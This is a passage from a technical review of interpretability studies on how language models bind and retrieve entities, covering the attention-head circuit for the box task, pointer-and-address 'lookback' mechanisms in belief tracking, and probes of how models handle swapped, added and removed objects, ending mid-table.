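The 72 entries are heads at particular tokens, and some heads appear more than once. Layer 11 head 23 is a Structure Reader, a Position Detector and a Position Transmitter. Layer 12 head 23 is both a Structure Reader and a Position Transmitter, and heads 0 and 14 of layer 13 are both Position Detectors and Position Transmitters. The circuit therefore has 67 different heads, out of the model's 1,024. A head has the same weights at every token, so its role depends on the input it receives there. Its output reaches only later layers, so layer 11 head 23 cannot pass information to itself from one "B" to the next and must connect to different heads in each role.

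Prakash and colleagues do not explain how the Position Detectors find the right "B" in the list, though the simplest possibility is that they match the letter. They also do not identify the heads that compute the order. The Structure Readers are poor candidates, because a head that attends mainly to "the cup is in Box B" cannot count the items that came before. It could pass on order information already present at those words, but another component would have had to put it there.

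### How the search found the heads

Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts to trace the circuit backwards from the output. The heads with the largest direct effect on the correct word attended mostly to the correct object, and these heads make up the Value Fetcher group. They then looked for heads that affect the Value Fetchers, and repeated this step for each new group.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. The first version of the circuit had 50 Value Fetchers, 10 Position Transmitters, 25 Position Detectors and 5 Structure Readers, 90 in total. Some were probably redundant, but removing heads one at a time would have been a poor test, since a head with a good substitute would look useless. For each head $v$, they therefore first removed a set $K$ of other heads from its group, choosing those whose absence made $v$ matter most, up to 30% of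 the group. They then measured how much accuracy $v$ still added:

$$\frac{F(\text{Cir} \setminus K) - F(\text{Cir} \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}{F(\text{Cir} \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}$$

Here $F$ is accuracy and $\text{Cir}$ is the circuit. If the circuit's accuracy were 0.40 without $K$ and 0.38 without both $K$ and $v$, $v$ would score about 5%. They dropped every head that scored below 1%, which removed ten Value Fetchers, three Position Transmitters and five Position Detectors and left 72 heads.

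With every other head mean-ablated, the circuit answered 66% of 500 prompts correctly, the same share as the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. Ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token had an average accuracy of 0.00, so the choice of heads matters. All the MLPs stayed in place, so the result does not show that the circuit's 72 heads can do the task alone.

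It doesn't show that these are the only heads that would work, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of small networks that found several error-free circuits for the same function, and work on indirect object identification where different prompt templates produced systematically different circuits. The search in Llama-7B used one template. The general layout seems less dependent on the model, since Tang and colleagues found four groups with matching roles in CodeLlama-13B. But they also used path patching, so their result could share any bias of that method.

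### Testing for the object, the label and the order

Path patching leaves open whether the Position Transmitters send the Value Fetchers the letter "B", the order "fourth" or even the word "cup". To distinguish these, Prakash and colleagues designed three kinds of counterfactual, which they illustrate with the same two lists of three boxes:

| List | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | document, Box X | pot, Box Y | cross, Box Z |
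| Alternate | book, Box A | cup, Box B | computer, Box C |

The original question is always about Box X, while the alternate question changes from test to test. The prediction depends on what information the patched heads carry.

| Test | Alternate question | If they carry the object | If they carry the label | If they carry the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B contains the | cup (target) | No match for "B" | pot |
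| Label | Box Y contains the | No object to carry | pot (target) | No order to carry |
| Position | Box C contains the | computer | No match for "C" | cross (target) |

If the heads carry none of these, the output should remain "document".

Of the word, the label and the place in the list, only the place can explain how the heads led the model to "cross" in the position test, because "computer" and "cross" share the same place. The word "cross" does not occur in the alternate prompt, so the heads cannot have supplied it. The label "C" would not have led the model to "cross", since the original prompt has no Box C.

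Unusually, the alternate question in the label test asks about a box that isn't in its own list. The alternate run therefore has no right answer or order to transmit, and the letter "Y" is the only useful information that heads could carry over from it.

For each group, Prakash and colleagues trained three masks on 1,000 examples, one mask per test, to find the heads that best produced the target. They then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples and repeated this ten times with different samples. All 40 Value Fetchers responded to the object test. Five of the seven Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors responded to the position test. Patching in the Value Fetchers' output from the alternate run tended to change the answer to that run's object. Patching in the Position Transmitters' output tended to change it to the object that the original input had at the alternate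 run's position.

These results fit the division of labour in the circuit. The Position Transmitters and the Value Fetchers write at the same token, but the Position Transmitters mainly write positional information, while the Value Fetchers mainly write a word. The positional information must take effect before the word appears, and path patching indicates that it does so through the Value Fetchers' queries.

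Masking did not reveal a clear role for the Structure Readers in any of the tests. Prakash and colleagues describe the Structure Readers' function as a mystery in slides for a conference talk. The name refers only to their attention pattern.

### The earlier search for variable binding

The method of learning masks from counterfactuals came from Davies and colleagues, three of whom later worked on the box circuit. They searched LLaMA-13B for the components that copy a variable's value to the last token, and found one MLP and nine attention heads. All nine heads are in layers 11 to 19 of the model's 40 layers.

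The components also worked for multiplication, which the search had not included. Patching them from a prompt with a different value changed the answer as predicted 84% of the time, compared with 11% without patching. Patching them from a prompt with multiplication in place of addition, or the reverse, did not change the answer 91% of the time. The components seem to supply a value that the model can use in different calculations. The test was small, with 90 examples for training and 90 for evaluation, and Davies and colleagues checked only the first digit of each answer.

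They also varied the penalty that keeps the mask small. Masks with far fewer than ten components did poorly at changing the answer, probably because some of the heads that copied the value remained unpatched. As with the Value Fetchers, the work seems to be spread over many heads.

The nine heads function like the Value Fetchers, but the experiment could not have found heads like the Position Transmitters. The two prompts in each pair gave the variable different values but stated them in the same place. A head that carried only the order would therefore have had nearly the same output in both runs, and patching it would have changed nothing. The position test for the box task was designed to detect this kind of head.

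### Blocking attention between tokens

Prakash and colleagues also checked the route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. They stopped every head at the last token, in all layers, from attending to one earlier token, then lifted the block layer by layer to see when accuracy recovered.

At the last token, heads in the earlier layers needed access to the label in the question, and heads in later layers needed access to the correct object. Blocking a randomly chosen token had no effect. When the experiment was repeated for heads at the question's label, those in the earlier layers needed access to the same label in the list.

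This agrees with the path from the list's "B" to the question's "B", then to the last "the", and then to "cup". The evidence is useful because it does not depend on having selected the right heads, but it is much coarser. A blocked head can neither match a token nor copy from it, so the test cannot separate queries from values or show whether the heads bring forward an order or something else. Prakash and colleagues did not block attention at the "B" in the list, where the Structure Readers operate.

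### Removing whole groups

The completeness test compares how well the circuit and the full model do without the same heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Structure Readers | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Position Detectors | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Position Transmitters | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Value Fetchers | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Random subsets of the circuit | 0.11 | 0.00 |

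The Position Detectors are the hardest to replace. Without them, the full model does no better than the circuit, and both are nearly always wrong. However, some of the damage may have little to do with order, because the group includes heads in layers as early as 1 and 4, and many later components could use their output.

Without the seven Position Transmitters, the circuit almost never answers correctly, but the full model's accuracy falls from 0.66 to 0.23, which is still above the 0.14 expected from guessing. Removing all 40 Value Fetchers lowers the full model's accuracy to 0.19. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the circuit is incomplete. Other heads may normally share the work, or backup heads may become active only when the usual ones are missing. The test does not distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, 72 heads are enough to match the model's accuracy, but the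 model has more than one way to find the box.

The case for the Structure Readers is much weaker. Removing them lowers the full model's accuracy by only 8 percentage points, and the circuit without them still answers 46% of prompts correctly, about 70% of its usual score. They also can't supply all the Position Detectors, because the earliest Structure Readers are in layer 8 and eight of the 20 Position Detectors are in layer 8 or below. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none of these eight can receive anything from a Structure Reader.

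The order may still be available without the Structure Readers because of how the test disables heads. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average. In a fixed template with single-token objects, the fourth label is always at the same token index. If Prakash and colleagues averaged each head's output separately at each index, the average at the fourth label would still identify it as the fourth. An ablated head could then still supply the order, even though it no longer responded to the words in the prompt. The circuit's accuracy of 0.66 would then be weak evidence about which heads compute the order at the start. This averaging would matter less for the Position Transmitters, because the last token is the same for every question and the average there would blend all seven orders.

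### Rechecking the Value Fetchers

Group labels also hide differences between heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent ran its own experiments on heads from published circuits, and its description of several Value Fetchers did not match the original one. The agent could have been wrong, so the researchers examined all 40 heads on 500 prompts.

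They measured how often each head attended most to the correct object, and how often its output, converted directly into word scores, favoured a wrong object from the list. They also replaced each head's output with one from another prompt and counted how often this raised the probability of the correct object by at least 1%, which should rarely happen if the head helps fetch the right answer. Some heads did not behave as the label implies. Haklay and colleagues note that assigning a head a single function becomes ambiguous when it shows a pattern on only some prompts.

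The researchers also tested the grouping as a whole, without using the names. They swapped the weights of each pair of heads, since swapping two heads that do the same job should hardly affect the model. They did this once for the weights that determine where a head attends and once for those that determine what it writes, and used the change in the model's predictions as the distance between the two heads. From these distances they calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to others. The original groups scored 0.17, compared with −0.24 for random groups and an average of −0.13 for the agent's. The four groups therefore reflect a real difference in function, but the low score suggests that their boundaries are quite blurred.

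### What kind of position the heads transmit

In the position test, the third objects of both lists also have the same token index and distance from the question, so the result "cross" could reflect order, token index or distance. Prakash and colleagues tried to separate the three by changing the alternate prompt and again patching the five Position Transmitters that had responded to the position test. The table gives the share of cases in which the output became the predicted object.

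| Change to the alternate prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra words before the list | 0.35 |
| Extra words after the list | 0.34 |
| Extra words between the object and its label | 0.38 |
| No commas between items | 0.38 |
| An eighth item at the end | 0.31 |
| An eighth item at the start, left out of the predicted order | 0.25 |
| Three empty boxes named before the wanted item | 0.20 |
| Wanted object "is not in" its box | 0.18 |
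| Wanted item reads "Box C contains the disk" | 0.16 |
| Prediction deliberately wrong by one item | 0.16 |

The baseline in the last row is 0.16, close to chance. Extra words had little effect on the signal wherever they were added. The words added before the list, "There are a bunch of boxes containing objects", are about as long as one item. If the heads transmitted a token index, the output should have shifted to roughly the next object, and the predicted object should have become rare. Extra words after the list increased the distance to the question by a similar amount, also with little effect.

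Adding an item at the start was more disruptive than adding one at the end. In the example with the item added at the start, the question was about the fifth of eight items, but the prediction was the fourth object in the original list, as if the added item did not count. A head that counts from the start of the list would transmit "fifth" and miss that target, so we would expect an ordering ID to produce a lower score. The evidence is not conclusive, since 0.25 is still above the baseline and only slightly below 0.31.

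Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the pairs of boxes and objects from the start of the context and also tracks how each pair is related. The position would then be relative to the list rather than the whole text, which agrees with what Dai and colleagues found at the question's label in Llama2-7B. The low score with three empty boxes could mean that the model counts empty boxes too, or that the unusual sentence disturbs the count.

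The effect of "is not in" is the main evidence that the relation matters. But after "the wheel is not in Box G", the question "Box G contains the" has no correct answer in the list, so the model may have no order to transmit. The reversed item, "Box C contains the disk", includes the exact words of the question, so the model could complete the repeated phrase without using the order.

Even in the most favourable variants, the five heads redirected the answer in only 38% of cases. The model is right only 66% of the time, which limits how high the score could go. The other two Position Transmitters, and any heads outside the circuit with the same function, continued to transmit the original order, so the Value Fetchers would have received two conflicting orders.

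## Pointers, addresses and payloads

The Value Fetchers in Llama-7B form their queries from the wanted item's order in the list. A query has no effect unless a key matches it, and the box-task study did not establish what the listed objects contribute to the match. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied both the queries and the keys in a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They call the operation a lookback and found that the model chains several lookbacks to answer questions about what characters in a story believe.

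### One source, two copies

A lookback starts with reference information, such as an ordering ID, at an early token. Attention heads copy this information to two places. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds the payload, which is information the model may use later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model uses the payload. In the box task, the address "fourth" would be stored with the payload "cup", and the pointer "fourth" at the final "the".

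A head at the later token forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. If $p$ is the pointer and $d_j$ is the address at token $j$, together they add

$$(W_Q\, p)^\top (W_K\, d_j)$$

to the attention score for that token. The score is high where the address matches, so the head attends there, and its value and output matrices bring the payload forward. The two copies don't have to be the same vector. They only have to match after the query matrix has transformed one and the key matrix the other, so a probe trained on the address may fail on the pointer.

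An induction head also relies on information that an earlier head has moved, but only for its key (K-composition). When "A" appears for the second time, the query comes from that "A" itself, while the key comes from the token after the first "A", where the earlier head has copied information about "A". A lookback needs moved information for its query as well, so it requires both Q-composition and K-composition. In a box question, for example, the final "the" has no information that matches "cup" until other heads copy the order to it.

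Prakash and colleagues suggest why a model that processes text from left to right would learn this. At the word "beer", the model has no information about which question will follow, and it cannot change the vector at "beer" once the question appears. Preparing an answer to every possible question would be less efficient than storing addresses with the words that might matter and building a pointer when the question comes.

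This is an intuition about training, and Prakash and colleagues did not test it. Li and Webb (2026) provide some related evidence in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on two entity–attribute pairs followed by one of the entities. Both a transformer and a plain MLP learned to use binding IDs, and exchanging the IDs switched the answer every time. The MLP receives all the tokens at once, so binding IDs can develop without left-to-right reading, although that reading order might still explain why transformers retrieve information by lookback. The variety of the training data mattered more. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the exchange switched the answer only 23% of the time.

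### Two lookbacks in a row

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of short stories called CausalToM, in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and under the instructions, characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers about 95% of these questions correctly, compared with 35% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly.

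The model has 80 layers, and the last token in the question about Carla and the cup is the colon after "Answer". The proposed sequence is as follows.

| Where | Layers | What the residual stream holds |
|---|---|---|
| "Carla" and "cup" in the story | 20–34 | "Second character" and "second object" |
| "coffee" in the story | 33–38 | Copies of both as an address, with "second drink" as the payload |
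| Final colon | By 34 | Copies of "second character" and "second object" as a pointer |
| Final colon | 34–52 | "Second drink", fetched by the first lookback |
| Final colon | After 56 | "coffee", fetched by the second lookback |

The first lookback matches the character and the object, and its payload is the drink's ordering ID rather than the word "coffee". Once that ID reaches the colon, it becomes the pointer for the second lookback, which matches it against the same ID at "coffee" and fetches the word.

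The character and object orders reach the colon through the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question. In the Llama-7B circuit, the order similarly passes through the question's box label. *Mixing Mechanisms* supports this part of the route with a different method, blocking attention. Stopping the last token from attending to the queried word in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the token after that word reduced accuracy to 6%.

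### The patch that produces "beer"

The clearest evidence for a pointer comes from patching the final colon. In the original story, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink. The counterfactual story introduces the characters and containers in the opposite order and uses different drinks, so its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the colon from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time.

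Patching any layer from 34 to 52 made the model consistently answer "beer". That is the wrong answer to both stories, and the word does not occur in the counterfactual one, so the transplanted vector cannot have supplied it. The vector must have carried something equivalent to "first", which later layers applied to the drinks in the original story. Patching a layer after 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the vector contained the word itself. The second lookback must therefore happen between layers 52 and 56.

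The switch was far more reliable than in the position test on Llama-7B, probably partly because patching the whole residual stream at the colon removes the original order, whereas other heads in Llama-7B could still supply it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is also much better at its task, and the experiment left out questions it got wrong.

Prakash and colleagues repeated the patch within a small subspace. They computed the singular vectors of 500 stored activations (the main directions along which the activations vary) and trained a mask to select some of them. If $P$ is the projection onto the selected directions, the patched vector is

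$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{counterfactual}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{original}}$$

Patching only the subspace produced the same switch to "beer". Patching the full vector had already shown that the pointer is present, so the subspace result only narrows down where in the vector it is.

The result "beer" does not show whether the colon holds the order of the drink or the orders of the character and container, because the first character in these stories uses the first container and the first drink. If the patched vector carried "first character" and "first container", the first lookback would find the original story's first drink and the output would still be "beer". The claim that there are two lookbacks therefore needs evidence from the drinks.

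### Changing the address and the source

To test the addresses, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual prompt that reversed the order of the two sentences and kept the same question. In the original run, they replaced each drink's vector with the same drink's vector from the counterfactual run. The word order doesn't change, but "beer" now has the identifiers of the second drink and "coffee" has those of the first. The pointer still refers to the second drink, so the answer should change from "coffee" to "beer".

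It did, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Neither word moved, so the model uses information stored at the drink words and does not find them by location alone. The effect also peaks well before layer 52, where the second lookback begins. This suggests that some information from the drink words reaches the colon long before the word itself does, as the first-lookback account requires.

However, the account also predicts that the exchange will keep working after layer 38. If the order stored at each drink is the address for the second lookback, exchanging it at layer 45, for example, should still lead to "beer". The weaker effect after layer 38 suggests that the second match depends partly on something else. Neighbouring tokens, which the patch does not change, may hold copies of the address, or the colon may by then hold a more direct reference to "coffee".

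Changing the source should have a different effect, because both copies come from it. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors at the characters and containers in the story with those from a run with the order reversed, so that Carla and the cup came first. If the new order spreads to both the address at "coffee" and the pointer at the colon, they will still match and the answer will remain "coffee". If the experimenters also freeze the vectors at the drinks, only the pointer will change and the answer should become "beer".

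Both predictions held, and patching layers 20 to 34 produced the switch to "beer". Together, these results are the best evidence that a single source supplies both the pointer and the address for the lookback. If the source had supplied only one, changing it would have caused a mismatch even without the freeze.

Another experiment changed the character and object orders separately, using questions that paired a character with the wrong container. Giving the queried character the other character's order changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink, so the first lookback seems to need both orders to match the same address.

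### When one character can see the other

Some stories include a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so Bob should also know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose a visibility lookback for these cases. The model creates a visibility ID at the added sentence, keeps one copy there as an address, and sends another to the later tokens as a pointer.

Prakash and colleagues took activations from a story in which one character could see the other and patched them into a story in which that character could not. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither patch was enough alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onwards. They interpret the gap as a mismatch, because each patch alone changes the address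 or the pointer but not both.

The gap is weaker evidence for a pointer than the "beer" result. If ordinary information about visibility moved from the sentence to the question over several layers, without any pointer, patching only one of them halfway through could also fail. Patching both would work with or without a pointer, because it transfers nearly everything that depends on visibility.

The payload is uncertain too. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences reduced the effect of the patch, which suggests that the model gathers information about the observed character at the visibility sentence. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the payload is that character's ordering ID, but they note that stories with two characters aren't enough to determine what the payload represents.

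Steele, Wen and Han (2026) argue in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that some beliefs do not need a lookback. They compared beliefs the model must infer from what a character saw with beliefs the text states, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue." In Qwen2.5-7B, changing whom the character saw changed 99% of the inferred beliefs, while adding a sentence about visibility changed none of the stated ones. Yet a subspace trained to control one kind of belief also controlled much of the other, so the two seem to share a representation.

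This shows that stated beliefs bypass the visibility step, but they may still rely on a lookback. The model still has to move "blue" from the sentence to the answer, and a lookback like the second one in CausalToM could do that.

### Other models and other stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, again with 80 samples each, and found the same sequence. They chose these models because both, like Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answered more than 80% of questions correctly with and without visibility sentences. The replications therefore provide little evidence about models that find the task hard. They patched only complete vectors because they lacked computing power, so it is unknown whether the pointers in these models also occupy small subspaces.

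Prakash and colleagues also tried BigToM, an existing benchmark of stories about belief. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the pointer appeared at the last token in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the ranges for CausalToM, but the subspaces were quite different. The model may use the same procedure for both sets of stories but encode "first" in different directions, in which case an intervention trained on one set would not work on the other. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because the benchmark's stories do not allow all the same changes.

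### Retrieval heads and abstract variables

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar final step in a task with no entities. The prompt gives examples of a pattern made from arbitrary tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and the model has to complete "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If it were ABB, the answer would be "ixe". With two examples, Llama-3.1-70B was right 95% of the time.

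According to Yang and colleagues, three sets of heads perform the task. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads represent tokens by the variables A and B, based on which tokens in an example are the same. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which variable comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads turn that variable back into a token. Yang and colleagues describe the variable as a pointer. The last stage fits the definition of a lookback quite well, with the predicted A as the pointer, the A bound to "ks" as the address, and "ks" as the payload.

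They found the heads by patching between two contexts, $c_1$ and $c_2$. To find heads that carry a variable, they used contexts in which the same token had a different role. To find heads that carry a token, they kept the rule the same and exchanged the tokens. For each head they calculated

$$s = \big(f(c_1^*)[y^*] - f(c_1^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c_1)[y^*] - f(c_1)[y]\big)$$

where $c_1^*$ is the patched run, $y$ is the original answer, $y^*$ is the answer the patch should produce, and $f(c)[y]$ is the logit of $y$. A high score means that patching the head shifted the output towards the predicted answer. At the last token, the heads that carried variables were in middle layers and those that carried tokens were in later ones. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds soon brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. In the control conditions, this took the removal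 of almost every head in the model.

Yang and colleagues also compared how similar the retrieval heads' queries, keys and values were across prompts. The queries mostly reflected the variable, the keys reflected both the variable and the token, and the values mostly reflected the token. A lookback would produce this pattern, since an address and its payload share a residual stream. But the comparison measures what the vectors represent and does not test whether the variable in the query makes the head attend to the right token.

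Despite their name, symbolic induction heads are largely separate from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the score for the symbolic role had a correlation of only 0.11 with the usual measure of an ordinary induction head. The variables may be less distinct from ordering IDs than they seem. In both patterns, A is always the first token of an example and B is the second, and Yang and colleagues propose that the abstraction heads build the variables from a token's relative position in its example.

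The three stages appeared in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models tested, but the evidence in GPT-2 was weak. Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* that the circuit works before a model does well on the task. Patching in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%.

A model can handle abstract variables without using retrieval heads to fetch their values by lookback. When Li and Webb trained small transformers on a version of this task, the networks developed symbol abstraction heads but no retrieval heads. They kept the two candidate tokens in separate subspaces at the last position and rotated those subspaces according to the rule, so that the right token ended up where the output layer could read it. Li and Webb suspect that retrieval heads develop only with training on a wider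 range of rules.

### From the residual stream to particular heads

The patches in the belief study show when a pointer is present at the colon and what happens when it changes. The result "beer" implies that something uses the order to select a drink, and only attention can bring the word forward. But because the patch changes the input to every later head at that token, it does not show which heads read the pointer or through which matrix.

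Prakash and colleagues looked for candidate heads by comparing each head's query weights with the pointer subspace. For head $i$, they calculated the size of $\tilde{W}_Q^{(i)} S$, where $\tilde{W}_Q^{(i)}$ is the head's part of the normalised query matrix and $S$ contains the directions of the subspace. Heads in later layers had the largest values, as expected if they carry out the second lookback. However, the calculation uses only the weights, so a head that is sensitive to those directions could still attend elsewhere on these prompts or not affect the answer.

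In Llama-7B, path patching traced a signal into the queries of particular heads but did not test the addresses. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, interchange interventions tested the pointer, the address and their common source but did not isolate the heads. Steele and colleagues found a subspace at the end of the question that selects between a character's belief and reality, but they say that identifying it with a lookback pointer would require a test on queries and keys.

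Such tests exist for other tasks. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) edit the queries and keys of selected heads directly. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) searched all 1,152 heads of a model that processes images and text, patching one head's query at a time. When the researchers stopped 32 of the heads they had identified from attending to the image, the model still gave the right answer in 88.2% of cases, so it has other ways of reaching it. A second search found no set of substitute heads that could redirect the answer.

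It is also unclear whether the identifiers in the belief task encode order. With two items, "first" and "second" could just as well be "earlier" and "latest", or two arbitrary labels that the model always assigns in the same sequence. Prakash and colleagues partly addressed this with stories that have three characters, three containers and three drinks. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same two lookbacks on these stories when there were no visibility sentences, so its identifiers are not limited to two values. None of the three models reliably answered the three-character questions with visibility sentences, so the visibility lookback remains untested with three characters.

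These tests can't distinguish a pointer that encodes a place in an order from one that encodes one of three arbitrary labels. To tell which it is, a researcher could shift the pointer by equal steps along one direction and check whether the answer moves to the next drink and then the one after, as Dai and colleagues did with boxes in Llama2-7B. Longer stories would make that test more informative, although order becomes a less reliable cue in longer lists.

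## What happens when the contents of a box change

Suppose Boxes R, S and T hold a rabbit, a sock and a toy, in that order, and the text then says to swap the contents of Boxes R and S. The correct answer to a question about Box R is now "sock". A lookback that used the original identifiers would fetch "rabbit", so the model has to take the swap into account somewhere between the list and the answer.

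Oh and Demberg, who use this example, distinguish two ways it could do so. In a global state update, the model rewrites its record of all the boxes when it reads the swap. Box R then shares an identifier with "sock" and Box S shares one with "rabbit", and the model answers any later question from the new record. In retrieval-conditioned rebinding, the original bindings stay as they are. The model stores some information about the swap and uses it only when a question arrives, to redirect the pointer from one identifier to another. For a swap of the pairs with identifiers $i$ and $j$, the redirection follows this rule:

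$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(m) = m \ \text{ for every other identifier } m$$

Identifiers are numbered from 0, and Box R starts with identifier 0. The rule changes this to 1, the identifier of "sock", and the model retrieves that word from its original place in the list. The model still uses identifier 2 to answer a question about Box T.

With several swaps, the model would have to apply the rule to the last swap first. Suppose the text goes on to swap Boxes S and T, then asks about Box S. Working backward, the second swap changes the pointer from 1 to 2 and the first leaves it at 2, which gives the right answer, "toy". In reading order, the first swap would change the pointer from 1 to 0 and the second would leave it at 0, which gives the wrong answer, "rabbit", which is in Box T by then. Redirecting the pointer can therefore take more sequential steps as the number of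 swaps grows, all of them after the question, while a model with an updated record needs only one lookup.

### Probing for an updated record

Tang and colleagues looked for such a record in box-task prompts with up to twelve operations. They trained probes on the residual stream at the final "the". For each of 100 objects, a global probe predicted which box held the object, or that none did, while a local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box in question. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes reached about 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. Probes for whether the text had mentioned an object also did well, so the final token has some information about the other objects but does not seem to encode which boxes they are in.

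The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the local probes work, because most of the objects in a text are not in the box in question and a probe that usually answers "no" will usually be right. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually there. When Tang and colleagues probed the box labels in the operation sentences for the box's contents up to that point, these figures were only 29% and 13%. The contents are much easier to read after the question than before it, as query-time tracking predicts. However, the probes on the operation sentences used only the last layer and would have missed a record held in the middle layers.

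CodeLlama-13B is also poor at the full task. When one operation affected the box in question, it listed the contents exactly right 5% of the time, or 13% excluding empty boxes. It is not very surprising that a model that usually fails lacks an updated record. Llama-3.1-70B scored 29% in the same format and 91% with two worked examples in the prompt, but the probes used the format without examples.

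The model might still work through the operations one at a time after the question, with each layer or group of layers applying the next one. A box that starts with a peach, gains a watch and then loses the peach goes through three states. If the model computed these in sequence at the final token, probes for the first state should peak in accuracy at earlier layers than probes for the last. Tang and colleagues tested this on prompts that the models had answered correctly, which avoids the problem of low accuracy. In both models, the probes for earlier states were most accurate around the same layers as the probes for the final state and less accurate overall, probably because successive states of a box share many objects. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel.

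### Adding an object

If a box already holds a cup and the text says to put a watch in it, both objects are correct answers. Tang and colleagues traced one circuit for objects from the initial list and another for objects added by a PUT sentence. Both circuits have the four groups of the static circuit. In CodeLlama-13B, the circuit for listed objects has 45 Value Fetchers, 26 Position Transmitters, 25 Position Detectors and 10 Structure Readers. The circuit for added objects has 37, 20, 40 and 21, respectively.

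Tang and colleagues measured the overlap between the two circuits' groups by dividing the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller group. The circuits shared some Value Fetchers and Position Transmitters but very few heads in the other two groups. They then replaced one group in each circuit with the corresponding group from the other and checked whether the circuit still found its object. The Structure Readers were the most interchangeable, although the two sets share few heads and are active at different tokens. Different heads can evidently do the same job, so low overlap does not imply a different mechanism. In Gemma-2-2B, every group was fairly interchangeable except the Position Detectors.

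The pointers for the two kinds of object also have the same form. In the original prompt of one pair, the box in question came first in the list and second among the PUT sentences. In the alternate prompt, it came second in the list and first among the PUT sentences. Tang and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final "the" from the alternate run into the original run. Doing this in the middle layers led the model towards the second listed object and the first added object of the original prompt, both of which were in other boxes.

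They then trained one mask to find the directions that carry the listed object's position and another for the added object's. Each mask worked about as well for the other object as for its own, and the two selected many of the same directions around layers 15 to 25. Patching these directions had about the same effect as patching the whole vector, which removes much of the concern about dormant pathways. Because both prompts have equally long lists, the experiment can't show whether the model continues the list's count or restarts it at the PUT sentences.

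These results concern only the first object in the answer. CodeLlama-13B began with a correct object 91% of the time but gave the complete answer 19% of the time, usually because it stopped after naming either the listed object or the added one. The two circuits explain how the model finds either object, but it also needs some way to combine them.

### Removing and moving an object

REMOVE is harder to study because success means that a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a sentence that removes an object. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but the removed object's logit rose the least, so it fell in the ranking. Its logit also fell relative to the others, though by less, when the sentence concerned a different box from the one being asked about. A model that tracked each box separately would have no reason to lower it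 in that case.

Tang and colleagues suspected that the model marks removed objects with a tag, and trained probes to classify every pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2", and more accurately at "2". The researchers then erased the directions the probes relied on, one layer at a time. Erasing them at "jar" in early layers brought the jar back into the answer and left the other objects in place, but erasing them at "2" had no such effect, even across many layers at once. The model doesn't seem to use the removal information at the box label, even though probes can decode it and it specifies the box.

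The tag the model uses marks the jar as removed but doesn't record which box it came from. This is hard to avoid because the model processes "jar" before the name of the box. Testing a prompt that names the box first ("From Box 2, remove the jar") would show whether the tag can become specific to a box. A general tag is enough for the standard box task because no object is ever in two boxes.

The model treats a MOVE sentence like a REMOVE and a PUT combined. It adds a removal tag to the object, and it adds information to the destination box's label that the object is now there. Erasing the tag makes the model put the object back in its old box, while erasing the information on the label makes it leave the object out of the new one. Erasing the same kind of information after a PUT sentence also makes the model leave out the added object.

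A removal tag that isn't tied to a particular box should cause mistakes that the standard task cannot reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations where these mistakes should occur and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Right answer | Error rate, CodeLlama-13B | Error rate, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
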